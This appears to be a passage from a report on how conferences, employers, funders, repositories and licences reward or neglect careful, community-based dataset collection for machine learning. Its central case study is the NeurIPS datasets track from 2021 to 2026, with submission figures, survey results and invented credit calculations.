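NeurIPS (2021) gave the track its own reviewing criteria and made reviewing single-blind, so reviewers knew who the authors were. Reviewers judged a paper's usefulness as well as its documentation, hosting and licensing plans, and any ethical problems. Authors had to explain how they had collected the data and would maintain it, for example in a datasheet of the kind Gebru and colleagues proposed. They also had to accept responsibility in writing for any violation of rights.

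The organisers set two deadlines, on 7 June and 27 August, to approximate continuous submission. A team that missed the first could submit 81 days later, and one whose paper was rejected in the first round could fix the major problems and resubmit the same year. If each attempt had the 30% chance of acceptance from the earlier invented example, two independent attempts would give a dataset a 51% chance within one cycle.

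Some of the 2021 rules suited slow or sensitive projects. In special cases, authors could release their data up to a year after submission. The organisers also invited papers on good ways to collect data even if the data had to stay private, which would have suited the Myanmar hate-speech team.

Communities that want to control their data would have had more trouble. Authors could restrict access only when the public good required it, as with medical records, and only through an established system that let a large section of the public apply and get quick access. Putting data behind a private transfer agreement for other reasons was grounds for rejection. Te Hiku Media's guardianship licence would probably not have met these conditions, so a group like Te Hiku could have published its methods but not its dataset. The organisers had a good reason for the rule, since nobody can check a result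 on data they can't see, but it favours people willing to give their data away.

### Submissions quadruple

The organisers' posts give these totals:

| Year | Submissions | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 484 | 174 | 36% |
| 2023 | 987 | Not given | Not given |
| 2024 | 1,820 | About 460 | 25.3% |
| 2025 | 1,995 | Not given | Not given |

The 2021 rate and the 2024 number of acceptances were calculated from the other figures. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Papers* (Vanschoren and Yeung, 2021) estimated that 55% of the accepted papers introduced new datasets, 20% introduced benchmarks and 25% both. By that estimate, about 139 papers presented a new dataset, compared with fewer than five in a typical earlier year.

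An increase that large in one year is strong evidence that NeurIPS's rules had been keeping datasets out, but weaker evidence that the track led anyone to collect more data. The organisers announced the track and closed its second round within the same year, and few teams could plan, collect, check and document a dataset in that time. Most of the 139 datasets must have been finished or well under way when the track was announced, and without it many would probably have gone to another conference or appeared in a paper about a method.

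The later growth could reflect new data collection, because by then researchers could plan a dataset knowing that NeurIPS might accept it. But general growth in machine learning would also have raised submissions, and the totals don't show how much each contributed. Growth slowed sharply in 2025, when submissions rose by less than 10%.

Acceptance also became harder. The track accepted 25.3% of submissions in 2024, almost the same as the main conference's 25.8%, and the organisers regarded this as progress towards equal standards. Equal standards may help dataset curators in the long run, because hiring committees have less reason to treat their papers as second-rate. NeurIPS also now publishes the track's papers in the same proceedings as main-track papers, whereas in 2021 it published them separately.

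The short-run effect is the opposite. In the invented example, a researcher gives up four quick papers to make a dataset. If the dataset has a 36% chance of acceptance, it must earn 2.8 times the credit of a quick paper when accepted to make up for them. If the chance is 25.3%, it must earn almost four times the credit.

The organisers' posts about the 2026 track don't include submission or acceptance totals. The track received at least 996 submissions, the number sampled in a check for AI-written text. Sokolov and Kogan (2026), in *NeurIPS 2026*, counted 7,896 accepted papers in the main track, a figure that excludes the dataset track.

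### Most new datasets arrive as benchmarks

In 2025, 84% of the track's accepted papers introduced a new dataset as part of a benchmark or another contribution to evaluation, according to NeurIPS. All other papers, including datasets meant mainly for training models, audits of old datasets and tools, made up at most 16%. In 2021, 55% of accepted papers introduced a dataset without a benchmark.

If the organisers accepted about a quarter of submissions in 2025, as they had in 2024, then 16% would be about 80 papers, compared with about 96 for the 55% in 2021. The number of datasets published for their own sake may therefore not have grown, even though submissions had quadrupled. This comparison could be off by a wide margin, because the organisers called their 2021 percentages rough estimates and may have distinguished datasets from benchmarks differently in 2025. However, a separate count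 by Giner-Miguelez, Gómez and Cabot is also consistent with no growth. They found 232 papers from 2021 to 2023 that only presented a dataset, an average of 77 a year.

Authors have good reasons to shift towards benchmarks. Other researchers must cite a benchmark when they report scores on it, so a successful one brings steady credit. Benchmarks can also be small, which had drawn some of Zhao and colleagues' curators to test sets. Large language models increased demand for benchmarks, and the organisers noted more papers on evaluating these models. Benchmarks can still be careful work, and one of Dholuo speech written and checked by Dholuo speakers would be both context-specific and participatory. But a team with a few months before a deadline can write test questions far more easily than it can record 100 hours of conversation.

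### How reviewers judged local datasets

By 2025 the track had 2,680 reviewers, up from 548 in its first year, and it used much the same procedures as the main conference. NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025) explains that reviewers can reject a paper about an algorithm because its mathematics is wrong, but a dataset is seldom "technically incorrect". Scores were therefore higher and closer together than in the main track, and decision-makers struggled to tell strong papers from weak ones.

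The chairs had particular trouble with small fields. They noted that a dataset that fills an important gap for a small research area might be worth as much as one for a popular problem. Scores alone could not settle such cases, so the chairs asked senior colleagues to rank the papers they oversaw. If a paper scored below the track's average of 4.25, the senior colleague had to describe its merits in detail. This could have helped a Kidaw'ida speech dataset with lukewarm reviews, as long as that colleague understood why it mattered. The chairs also wanted accepted papers to meet standards for impact and scientific relevance, but admitted they still had to explain these criteria better.

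After announcing their decisions, the organisers sent an anonymous survey to authors and reviewers about that year's new requirements. Authors had to host their data on a lasting public site and describe it in Croissant, a standard format that software can read. The 851 authors and 155 reviewers who replied were mostly positive:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Authors who found hosting their data a smooth experience | 82% |
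| Authors who thought the requirements improved quality standards | 63% |
| Authors who thought reviews became fairer or more thorough | 58% |
| Authors who said review quality needed improvement | 25% |
| Reviewers who found the datasets easy to access | 77% |
| Reviewers who did not look at the data themselves | 11% |

The roughly 17 reviewers in the last row judged the datasets from the papers alone. The real share may be higher, because fewer than 6% of the track's reviewers answered, and the conscientious ones were probably more likely to. A reviewer who doesn't open the files can't notice bad transcripts or mislabelled photographs, so authors who spent months checking their data gain nothing from it over authors who merely describe their checking well. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict less checking as a result.

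Some of the dissatisfied authors complained that reviewers relied on AI-generated feedback or took little part in discussion. Others said reviewers valued new methods over real-world use, a complaint similar to the one that had led to the track. The organisers acknowledged that their reviewers were not diverse enough and covered too few specialist fields. They suggested that future authors might have to include a section demonstrating a dataset's impact. That could help a project that already has users, as Te Hiku's did, but communities often start using a dataset long after the paper is due.

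### The change of name in 2026

For 2026 the organisers renamed the Datasets and Benchmarks Track the Evaluations and Datasets Track. They explained that scientific conclusions often depend on what researchers measure and how, so evaluation deserved study in its own right. NeurIPS (2026) still welcomes datasets for any purpose, including training, but authors must now explain what claims their data can support and how others should assess a model built with the data. The organisers said, for example, that a paper releasing a large collection without specifying the problem it addresses would not qualify.

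Most speech or text projects can meet this requirement easily. The Puno Quechua team, for instance, could state that its data supports claims about word error rates and that its spontaneous test speech lasted only 16 minutes, which would make the result more useful. The requirement is harder to meet when people gather data mainly to preserve a language or record a community's knowledge and have no model in mind. They would have to invent an evaluation to qualify, and might do better with an archive or a linguistics journal.

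In some ways the new scope suits careful work better. Authors do not have to beat an earlier result, and the organisers invite negative results, user studies and audits of existing datasets. A researcher who spent a year finding out why a popular benchmark fails in Nigeria could submit that work without building a new dataset.

NeurIPS also reversed one of the track's original reforms by making double-blind review the default for 2026. It had required single-blind review in 2021 and made it optional in 2025. Authors can still ask for single-blind review if their paper centres on a dataset that they can't anonymise for scientific or ethical reasons. Most community projects would qualify, since the names of the language and the partner organisation usually identify the team. NeurIPS has dropped the second deadline too, so a team that misses the May date waits a year, compared with 81 days in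 2021.

Documentation rules became stricter in 2026. The year before, the organisers had let authors choose whether to fill in Croissant's responsible-AI fields, which describe a dataset's collection, biases and any sensitive content, and very few did. Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*, made a minimum set of these fields compulsory and supplied an online editor and a checking tool. Reviewers would see a flag on any dataset submission without them. Vanschoren and colleagues gave limitations, possible biases and intended use as examples of what to cover, but did not mention whether the people in the data had any say in its collection.

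Papers also became quicker to write. The AI-text check in NeurIPS (2026) used a commercial detector that splits each paper into passages and flags those that look machine-written. Among 996 submissions sampled from the dataset track in each year, the share with at least half their passages flagged rose from 5.6% in 2025 to 43.7% in 2026. The share with at least 90% flagged rose from 0.8% to 9.3%. The exact figures depend on the detector's settings. When the organisers tried shorter passages on another track's papers, the share with at least 90% flagged fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. But they used the same default settings for both years of the dataset track, so the comparison still shows a large increase.

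AI help with writing saves a larger share of the total time on a quick project than on a slow one. A team that spends a month writing test questions and another writing the paper may save several weeks out of two months, while a team that spends a year on recording and transcription may save the same several weeks out of more than a year. If faster writing let the researcher in the invented example produce five quick papers instead of four, a dataset with a 30% chance would need 4.2 times the credit of a quick paper to match them, up from 3.3.

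### Who collected the data?

The growth in dataset papers does not show how many more of them come from local or participatory projects. No one has published a count of the track's papers in which the people concerned helped decide what to collect. The closest study is *On the Readiness of Scientific Data Papers* (Giner-Miguelez, Gómez and Cabot, 2024), which compares the 232 dataset papers with 4,041 papers from *Scientific Data* and *Data in Brief*, two journals that publish datasets from all the sciences. It used a program built around a language model to search each paper for the details that guides such as *Datasheets for Datasets* recommend.

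| Detail in the paper | Two data journals | NeurIPS track |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on where the data applies | 8.1% | 65.1% |
| Social concerns such as bias or privacy (data about people) | 12.4% | 58.4% |
| Plans for maintaining the data | 0.4% | 53.9% |
| Tests with a machine learning model | 8.8% | 93.5% |
| Who the people in the data are (data about people) | 64.2% | 37.6% |
| Who labelled the data | 3.6% | 2.2% |
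| Who collected the data | 3.9% | 2.6% |

The first three rows suggest that the track's rules worked. Its papers were much more likely to state their data's limits and maintenance plans, and 91% of the NeurIPS papers came with a documentation attachment. Kunilovskaya and colleagues, who compared the same venues before and after a change, found no clear effect from the ACL checklist. Giner-Miguelez and colleagues compared different kinds of venue, so differences between machine learning and the other sciences may explain part of the gap. Their program also counted a detail as present even when it was thin, and they noticed that much of the NeurIPS documentation was sparse.

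The last row matters most for participation. Only six of the 232 NeurIPS papers described the people who collected the data. The recommended guides include questions about these people, but optional questions were evidently not enough to get the information reported. Without it, a reader often can't tell whether a dataset came from local speakers or a vendor's staff, or whether any of them could change the project's terms. The papers would therefore look much the same whether participatory datasets had become more common or rarer since 2021.

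Researchers could make a better count, but not with a computer program alone. Kunilovskaya and colleagues picked 61 papers for their hand-coded test but could keep only 41, because people could not agree reliably on what the rest described. Those questions were about ordinary annotation. It would be harder to determine who had influence over a project, and researchers would probably have to ask the teams directly.

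### Journals and rolling submission

Data journals already publish much context-specific work. Medical imaging, water and climate, biodiversity and farming were among the most common subjects in Giner-Miguelez and colleagues' sample, and the examples include soils in New Zealand's main farming regions and a speech corpus for Collao, a variety of Quechua. Authors or their close collaborators did 88% of the collecting, and crowdsourcing accounted for less than 1%. Journals accept submissions throughout the year, so a team can finish its fieldwork before writing it up.

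The drawback of data journals for machine learning researchers is that fewer colleagues will notice their work. Vanschoren and Yeung argued in 2021 that these journals pay little attention to how data relates to machine learning. Few journal papers test a model, which supports their argument. Journals can also improve documentation if they ask for it. In *Scientific Data*, 12.4% of papers stated the limits of their data, compared with 0.7% in *Data in Brief*. The *Scientific Data* papers that did so often used the journal's standard usage notes section, which gives authors an obvious place for it.

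A journal can also share in a conference's prestige. The NeurIPS organisers announced that 88 papers from journals with rolling submission would be presented at the 2026 conference (NeurIPS, 2026). An author can therefore publish when the work is ready and still reach the NeurIPS audience. The papers came from *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (64), the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (16) and the *Annals of Statistics* (8). None came from the *Journal of Data-centric Machine Learning Research* (DMLR), which specialises in work on data.

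## Proposals to fund and credit slow data work

Conferences and journals can accept dataset papers, but employers decide how much those papers count in a career, and funders decide whether a team can afford the work. Researchers have proposed changes for employers, funders, companies, data repositories and the communities that data comes from. Many of these changes would reward anyone who produces a dataset, and would reward participation itself only if teams had to give contributors a say to qualify.

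### Hiring and promotion

Committees that count papers favour researchers who publish many of them. The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), published in 2013, recommends that institutions consider datasets and software as well as papers, and that they not judge researchers by the journals they publish in. Members of the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA), formed in 2022, commit to recognising more kinds of work and to relying mainly on expert judgement. Both are voluntary, and neither specifies how to weigh a dataset against papers.

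A committee could avoid that question by reading each candidate's best work and ignoring the total. With the odds in the invented credit example, someone who writes only quick papers over a four-year doctorate has a 99% chance of at least one acceptance, and someone who builds only datasets has a 76% chance. If the committee credits one accepted work per person, a dataset paper needs about 1.3 times the credit of a quick paper for both choices to bring the same expected credit, compared with 3.3 times if the committee counts everything. The real ratio would be higher than 1.3, because the best of several quick papers is usually better than the average one.

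Reading candidates' work takes longer than counting their papers, so a committee with hundreds of applicants may go back to counting. A single department can't change the job market, since its doctoral students will apply elsewhere. This is the main argument for a coalition of departments. Even a committee that reads the work could reward a dataset that a vendor collected with no local input, unless it asks candidates to say who decided what to collect.

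### Citing datasets

Committees also need evidence that people use a dataset. Citations of the paper that introduced it are an imperfect measure of use, as one curator complained to Zhao and colleagues.

*Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) recommends that repositories give every dataset a DOI (a permanent identifier like those that journals assign to papers), a ready-made citation and usage counts. Kaggle and Hugging Face, two widely used repositories, already issue DOIs, and a third, OpenML, counts downloads and the experiments that use each dataset. Longjohn and colleagues expect such credit to encourage more careful work but did not test whether it does.

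Many researchers would welcome more credit. In a 2023 survey with 6,091 responses, cited in *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics*, 60% felt they did not get enough recognition for sharing data. Computing researchers were significantly more likely to name citations as their main motive for sharing. But almost 75% of respondents had never received any support with publishing data. In a 2018 survey of 7,719 researchers, the most common obstacle was working out how to organise the data (46%), followed by licensing (37%) and choosing a repository (33%). Only 26% mentioned a lack of time and 19% the cost. Better citation would not remove the practical obstacles, but a university could reduce them by hiring a data librarian.

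These surveys covered many sciences and asked about sharing data, so they can't show how many people would collect more data if they got more credit. One estimate is that sharing data increases citations by 25%. If credit followed citations, sharing would bring 1.25 times as much credit, far below the 3.3 times that the dataset in the invented example needs.

Citations also miss use outside research. A radio station in Kenya could rely on a Kidaw'ida speech recogniser every day without anyone citing the recordings used to train it.

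### Credit when a model trains on everything

Datasets are harder to cite when a model learns from thousands of them at once. In August 2026, physicists met at Stanford University to plan a shared database for angle-resolved photoemission spectroscopy (ARPES), which studies materials by measuring the electrons that light knocks out of them. The field has four decades of measurements, many on ageing drives in individual laboratories. *Framework for an AI-Ready ARPES Community Database* (Shen, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes what the participants wanted in return for contributing.

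The most popular condition, with 17 votes, was citation credit when someone reuses the data. It combined four suggestions, including credit for the students who took the measurements and the people who grew the samples. Participants broadly agreed that anyone who reuses an identifiable dataset should cite it. They did not settle what people owe when they train a model on the whole database, or whether companies should be allowed to do so. Only 48 people voted, and the organisers combined the votes for similar suggestions, so the totals show what mattered to those present but can't be generalised to the whole field.

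Shen and colleagues list several ways to give credit for training:

- cite the database as a whole;
- publish a manifest that names every dataset used to train a model;
- show contributors how often people use their data;
- estimate how much each dataset improved the model.

Data Shapley is one method for estimating how much a dataset contributes to a model's performance. It averages the improvement from adding the dataset over every order in which the datasets could be added. In an invented example, a speech recogniser scores 0 before training, 60 after training on dataset A alone, 50 on dataset B alone and 70 on both. A adds 60 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its credit is 40. B adds 50 or 10, so its credit is 30. Without A, B's credit would have been 50 for the same work.

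Calculating the exact contribution of each of 20 datasets would involve more than a million combinations. Shen and colleagues regard such methods as exploratory because they require a lot of computation, depend on the particular model and have never been validated as measures of scholarly contribution. For context-specific data, the choice of test may matter most. If the test contains only English and Chinese, Kidaw'ida recordings will receive almost no credit, however much they help Kidaw'ida speakers.

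A manifest is cheaper and harder to dispute. A speech project could use one to name its recruiters and transcribers, as the physicists want to name their sample growers. This would make participants' work visible but wouldn't give them influence over the project.

One speaker suggested rewarding data contributions with something other than citations, by considering them when a group applies for time on the large shared machines that many ARPES experiments need. The nearest equivalent in machine learning would be computing time, which a laboratory would value but which would mean little to the people whose speech it had recorded.

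### Repositories that check and repair data

A dataset can have a DOI and thousands of citations and still contain errors. The UCI Machine Learning Repository hosts a 1994 dataset of customer records from a German bank. According to Longjohn and colleagues, its documentation mixed up or misdescribed the values of eight variables, so that renters appeared as homeowners. The statistician Ulrike Groemping traced the papers behind the data and donated a corrected version in 2019, but machine learning researchers have continued to use the original widely.

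Longjohn and colleagues propose that repositories catch such errors earlier by reviewing datasets before release, collecting users' complaints, numbering each version and naming a person to answer questions. Specialist archives often have a community of experts who can review datasets. General repositories host data from every field, so they would need outside help, for example from the Data Curation Network, a group of expert curators. This reviewing will add to unrewarded data work unless repositories pay the reviewers or credit them by name.

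Some large repositories, such as Zenodo and Mendeley, see their job as providing storage and do not review data. A team that fails a stricter repository's review can upload the same files to one of these, which limits what the review can achieve. The problem is serious for data about people. In one survey of 100 papers that introduced datasets with human subjects, only five mentioned review by an ethics board. Repository checks would have more effect if conferences and funders accepted only datasets that had passed them.

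In October 2026 Yoo and colleagues, who had found hundreds of little-used self-driving datasets, proposed a shared platform for such data. One group could contribute raw recordings and another could label them, with separate credit for each, so no group would have to pay for everything. Users would report errors and repair broken software, and the platform would keep the files online after the original students had left. It would also show where driving models fail, so that contributors could see which places and conditions need more data. The proposal includes an early version of the platform, but its effect on how people use the datasets is still unknown.

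Yoo and colleagues argue that although companies are already releasing larger and more varied datasets, a robotaxi company has little commercial reason to record roads in rural Southeast Asia. This seems right, but their plan for rewarding contributors is less convincing. They suggest download counts, usage tracking and community ratings, but people mostly download datasets they have already heard of, so a popularity score could reproduce the concentration that the platform is meant to correct. Separate credit for labels could also encourage people to label scenes from places they have never visited. Local labellers might interpret those scenes differently if drivers there use their horns and headlights in other ways.

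The platform would need an owner and a steady income. Yoo and colleagues point to iNaturalist, a site for wildlife sightings with a steering committee drawn from several groups. The physicists shared this worry, and maintenance and management got 24 votes, more than any other concern. Some wanted to pool money for professional staff. Others suggested that laboratories take turns, but commenters objected that some groups have far fewer people than others.

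### Promotion and pay in companies

Sambasivan and colleagues recommended that employers recognise data work in performance reviews and promotions. They also wanted teams to measure how well data represents the world, not only how well a model fits the data. They said universities should teach data collection, and field partners such as nurses and farmers should share in the credit and rewards.

A company is better placed than a hiring committee to judge data work, because managers can look at the data itself. But data cascades can take years to appear and many employers review staff annually, so reviews would tend to reward people who delivered a dataset on time, including those whose mistakes had not yet been found. Companies could look back at older datasets when they decide on promotions, though some of the people responsible would have left by then. Another option, which follows from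 the multitask model, is a salaried data post. Outsiders can't easily tell whether either approach works, because companies seldom publish enough about promotions to compare them with the quality of their data.

Zhao and colleagues recommend a norm of paying data workers at least the local minimum wage, together with laws to protect them. Several curators they interviewed wanted to pay fairly but could not check whether they were. One had to accept a vendor's word because its exact rates were confidential. Another said that platforms leave decisions about pay to individual researchers, which creates the wrong incentives. Vendors would therefore also need to disclose what they pay workers, so that clients can check whether they are keeping to the minimum.

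An hourly minimum wage would give data workers more time for each task only if clients also dropped tight time limits. Google's chatbot raters already earned more than the US federal minimum, and their main complaint about quality was the lack of time. A higher price per label may also lead companies to buy fewer labels or use a model to produce them.

Sharing rewards with field partners could help most where people collect data on top of a full-time job. But a nurse who is paid to collect data still needs time to do it. Her employer has to remove some of her other duties, and the AI team rarely has any authority over those.

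None of these measures gives workers influence over the data, but a change to the vendor's contract might. One curator complained to Zhao and colleagues that the design of a vendor's platform had kept workers from giving direct feedback. A client could insist that workers have a way to question the instructions, pay them for the time this takes, and record any changes it makes in response.

### Licences that return value or control

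An open licence such as the Kidaw'ida project's CC0 gives a Kenyan start-up and the largest technology company the same terms. The larger company will probably gain more because it has more computing power and customers. Community licences are meant to correct this imbalance.

Te Hiku Media's guardianship licence keeps decisions about access with a Māori organisation. African lawyers and researchers have instead tried licences meant to share benefits. The Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence gives users in developing countries easier terms than users in rich ones, who are expected to share benefits in return. The Esethu licence, released in 2025 with a dataset of isiXhosa speech, also aims to return value to the language community. A community could receive money under a benefit-sharing licence and still be unable to refuse a use it disliked, while Te Hiku can refuse but may earn nothing.

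These terms are all hard to enforce. Lawyers have not settled whether a model trained on a dataset counts as a derivative work, and Longjohn and colleagues warn that licences written for other purposes may not restrict commercial training effectively. Users often don't know the terms. A survey of more than 1,800 text datasets found that 69% had no specified licence on Hugging Face. Model developers seldom publish full lists of their training data, so a community may never learn that someone has broken its terms. The training manifests that the physicists discussed would help communities too.

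Restrictions also create problems for other people. Yoo and colleagues point out that researchers can't combine datasets whose licences conflict. At the physicists' workshop, the idea of asking permission for each use attracted more comments than any other, mostly hostile. One participant warned that if most contributors insisted on permission, "the database loses its purpose." The strongest example against asking permission for each use is the Protein Data Bank. Decades after its founding, it supplied much of the training data for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, which nobody could have asked contributors to permit in the 1970s.

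Unlike a protein structure, a recording of a grandmother's story may contain things her family would not want a stranger to hear. The case for community control is strongest for personal or sacred material and for communities that outsiders have exploited before. Openness matters most when other people need to check a claim. A community could often let outsiders check the accuracy of a speech recogniser like Te Hiku's by publishing a test sample, with the speakers' consent, and keeping control of the rest.

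The physicists considered a different compromise, in which contributors let others train a model on their data and release the model but not the data. This would suit a laboratory worried about a rival publishing first, but it would suit Te Hiku badly because the model is what a company would want to sell.

A licence rewards participation only if the community holds it. If a university owns the recordings and chooses the terms, speakers have no more control than under a standard contract. Even a community organisation has to show that it speaks for its members, who may disagree about whether to share the recordings.

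### Longer grants and money for upkeep

Funders can directly address short projects, missing maintenance budgets and unpaid partners. *Funding AI for Good* (Lin, Kawakami and colleagues, 2025) analysed 35 calls for proposals and grant announcements from 2017 to 2025, covering about $410 million from 23 funders. The programmes applied AI to social problems such as public health and climate change, and only some paid for datasets.

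Projects could last from three months to five years, with a median of 18 months. An 18-month grant that began when the Aboriginal English partners signed their agreement would have left at most two months for recording, transcription and release. Money reserved for datasets can also run out too early, as the Lacuna Fund's one-year grant for Kidaw'ida did.

Funders also rarely paid for anything once a system was in use. Google's AI Impact Challenge asked applicants how they would "sustain and grow the impact" of their work, but did not mention further funding. A climate programme funded by Canadian and Swedish agencies told teams to find that funding themselves. Zhao and colleagues recommend that funders pay for maintenance and treat a long-term maintenance plan as a research contribution. Lin and colleagues, who interviewed community organisations for *Come to us first*, had already urged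 funders to lengthen their grants and to pay for work with those organisations as well as for tools.

The main objection is that budgets are fixed, so a funder that doubles the length of its grants without cutting the yearly amount can support only half as many projects. Maintenance money can also go to datasets that nobody needs. A funder could ask for evidence of use before renewing a grant, but it should accept a letter from a community that relies on the data as evidence, since download counts would favour datasets that are already popular.

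### Paying for a say

Some funders already ask applicants to involve communities. The calls that Lin and colleagues analysed include these conditions:

| Call | What it asks for | Could a team comply without giving contributors a say? |
|---|---|---|
| Lacuna Fund, datasets for language and for drug-resistant infections | Local use and upkeep of the dataset, and benefits shared with data providers or the community | Yes, because people can benefit from decisions they did not make |
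| A programme on language models in low- and middle-income countries | Leaders from those countries, with priority if at least 80% of the money goes to institutions there | Yes, if the money goes to a university that consults nobody |
| Science Foundation Ireland prize | A "societal impact champion" in the core team who helps choose the problem | Yes, if the champion is an outside professional |
| Wellcome Mental Health Data Prize, Africa | Team members who have lived with mental health problems, and community engagement at every stage | Less easily, though other members could outvote them |

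How much such conditions matter depends on the scoring rules. Wellcome gave engagement 10% of the marks. A team that scored 90% on everything else and nothing for engagement would get 81 points, while a team that scored 80% on everything else and full marks for engagement would get 82. Perfect engagement therefore barely makes up for a ten-point gap elsewhere, and a strong technical team could neglect it and still win. A minimum score for engagement would prevent this by excluding any team that fell below it, however strong its technical work.

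Teams can also promise participation and not deliver it. According to *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026), about a dozen institutions provide most of the estimated $350 million to $600 million a year for AI in development, and none is known to require independent evaluation of what it funds. If two or three of them began requiring it, much of the field could be affected. An evaluator could ask contributors how they had influenced the project, which no dataset paper would reveal.

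Lin and colleagues recommend making community members co-leaders or co-applicants who receive money directly. This addresses the problem of universities taking over applications because they usually win the funding. It also lets a partner leave the project without losing its whole budget, if the funder allows it. Small organisations may struggle with a large funder's accounting rules, so they would need money for administration too. Lin and colleagues found that none of the 35 documents offered training in working with communities, although technical training and computing resources were standard.

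Funders could also let communities help write the call for applications. Wellcome's first mental health prize, for Britain and South Africa, attracted fewer South African applications than expected. For the African prize, Wellcome worked with the African Population and Health Research Center, which helped choose the themes and led the selection of applications. The new call gave teams more time, supplied a review of African research and put a person with lived experience on the selection panel. Lin and colleagues studied the documents, not the projects that followed, so they can't show whether the changes led to better work.

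Other funders may find this hard to copy. Lin and colleagues cite interviews with eight people who decided on development grants, a process that rarely included community participation. Distance, language and a lack of institutional incentives got in the way, so the people who could change researchers' incentives also lack incentives to involve communities.

The most far-reaching proposal is to fund relationship building as a separate stage, before anyone has defined a problem or a dataset. Lin and colleagues note that building these relationships can take months or even years. A community that has been paid for its time during that stage can turn the project down without losing out. If it does, the funder would have to accept a grant that produced no dataset, model or paper as properly spent.
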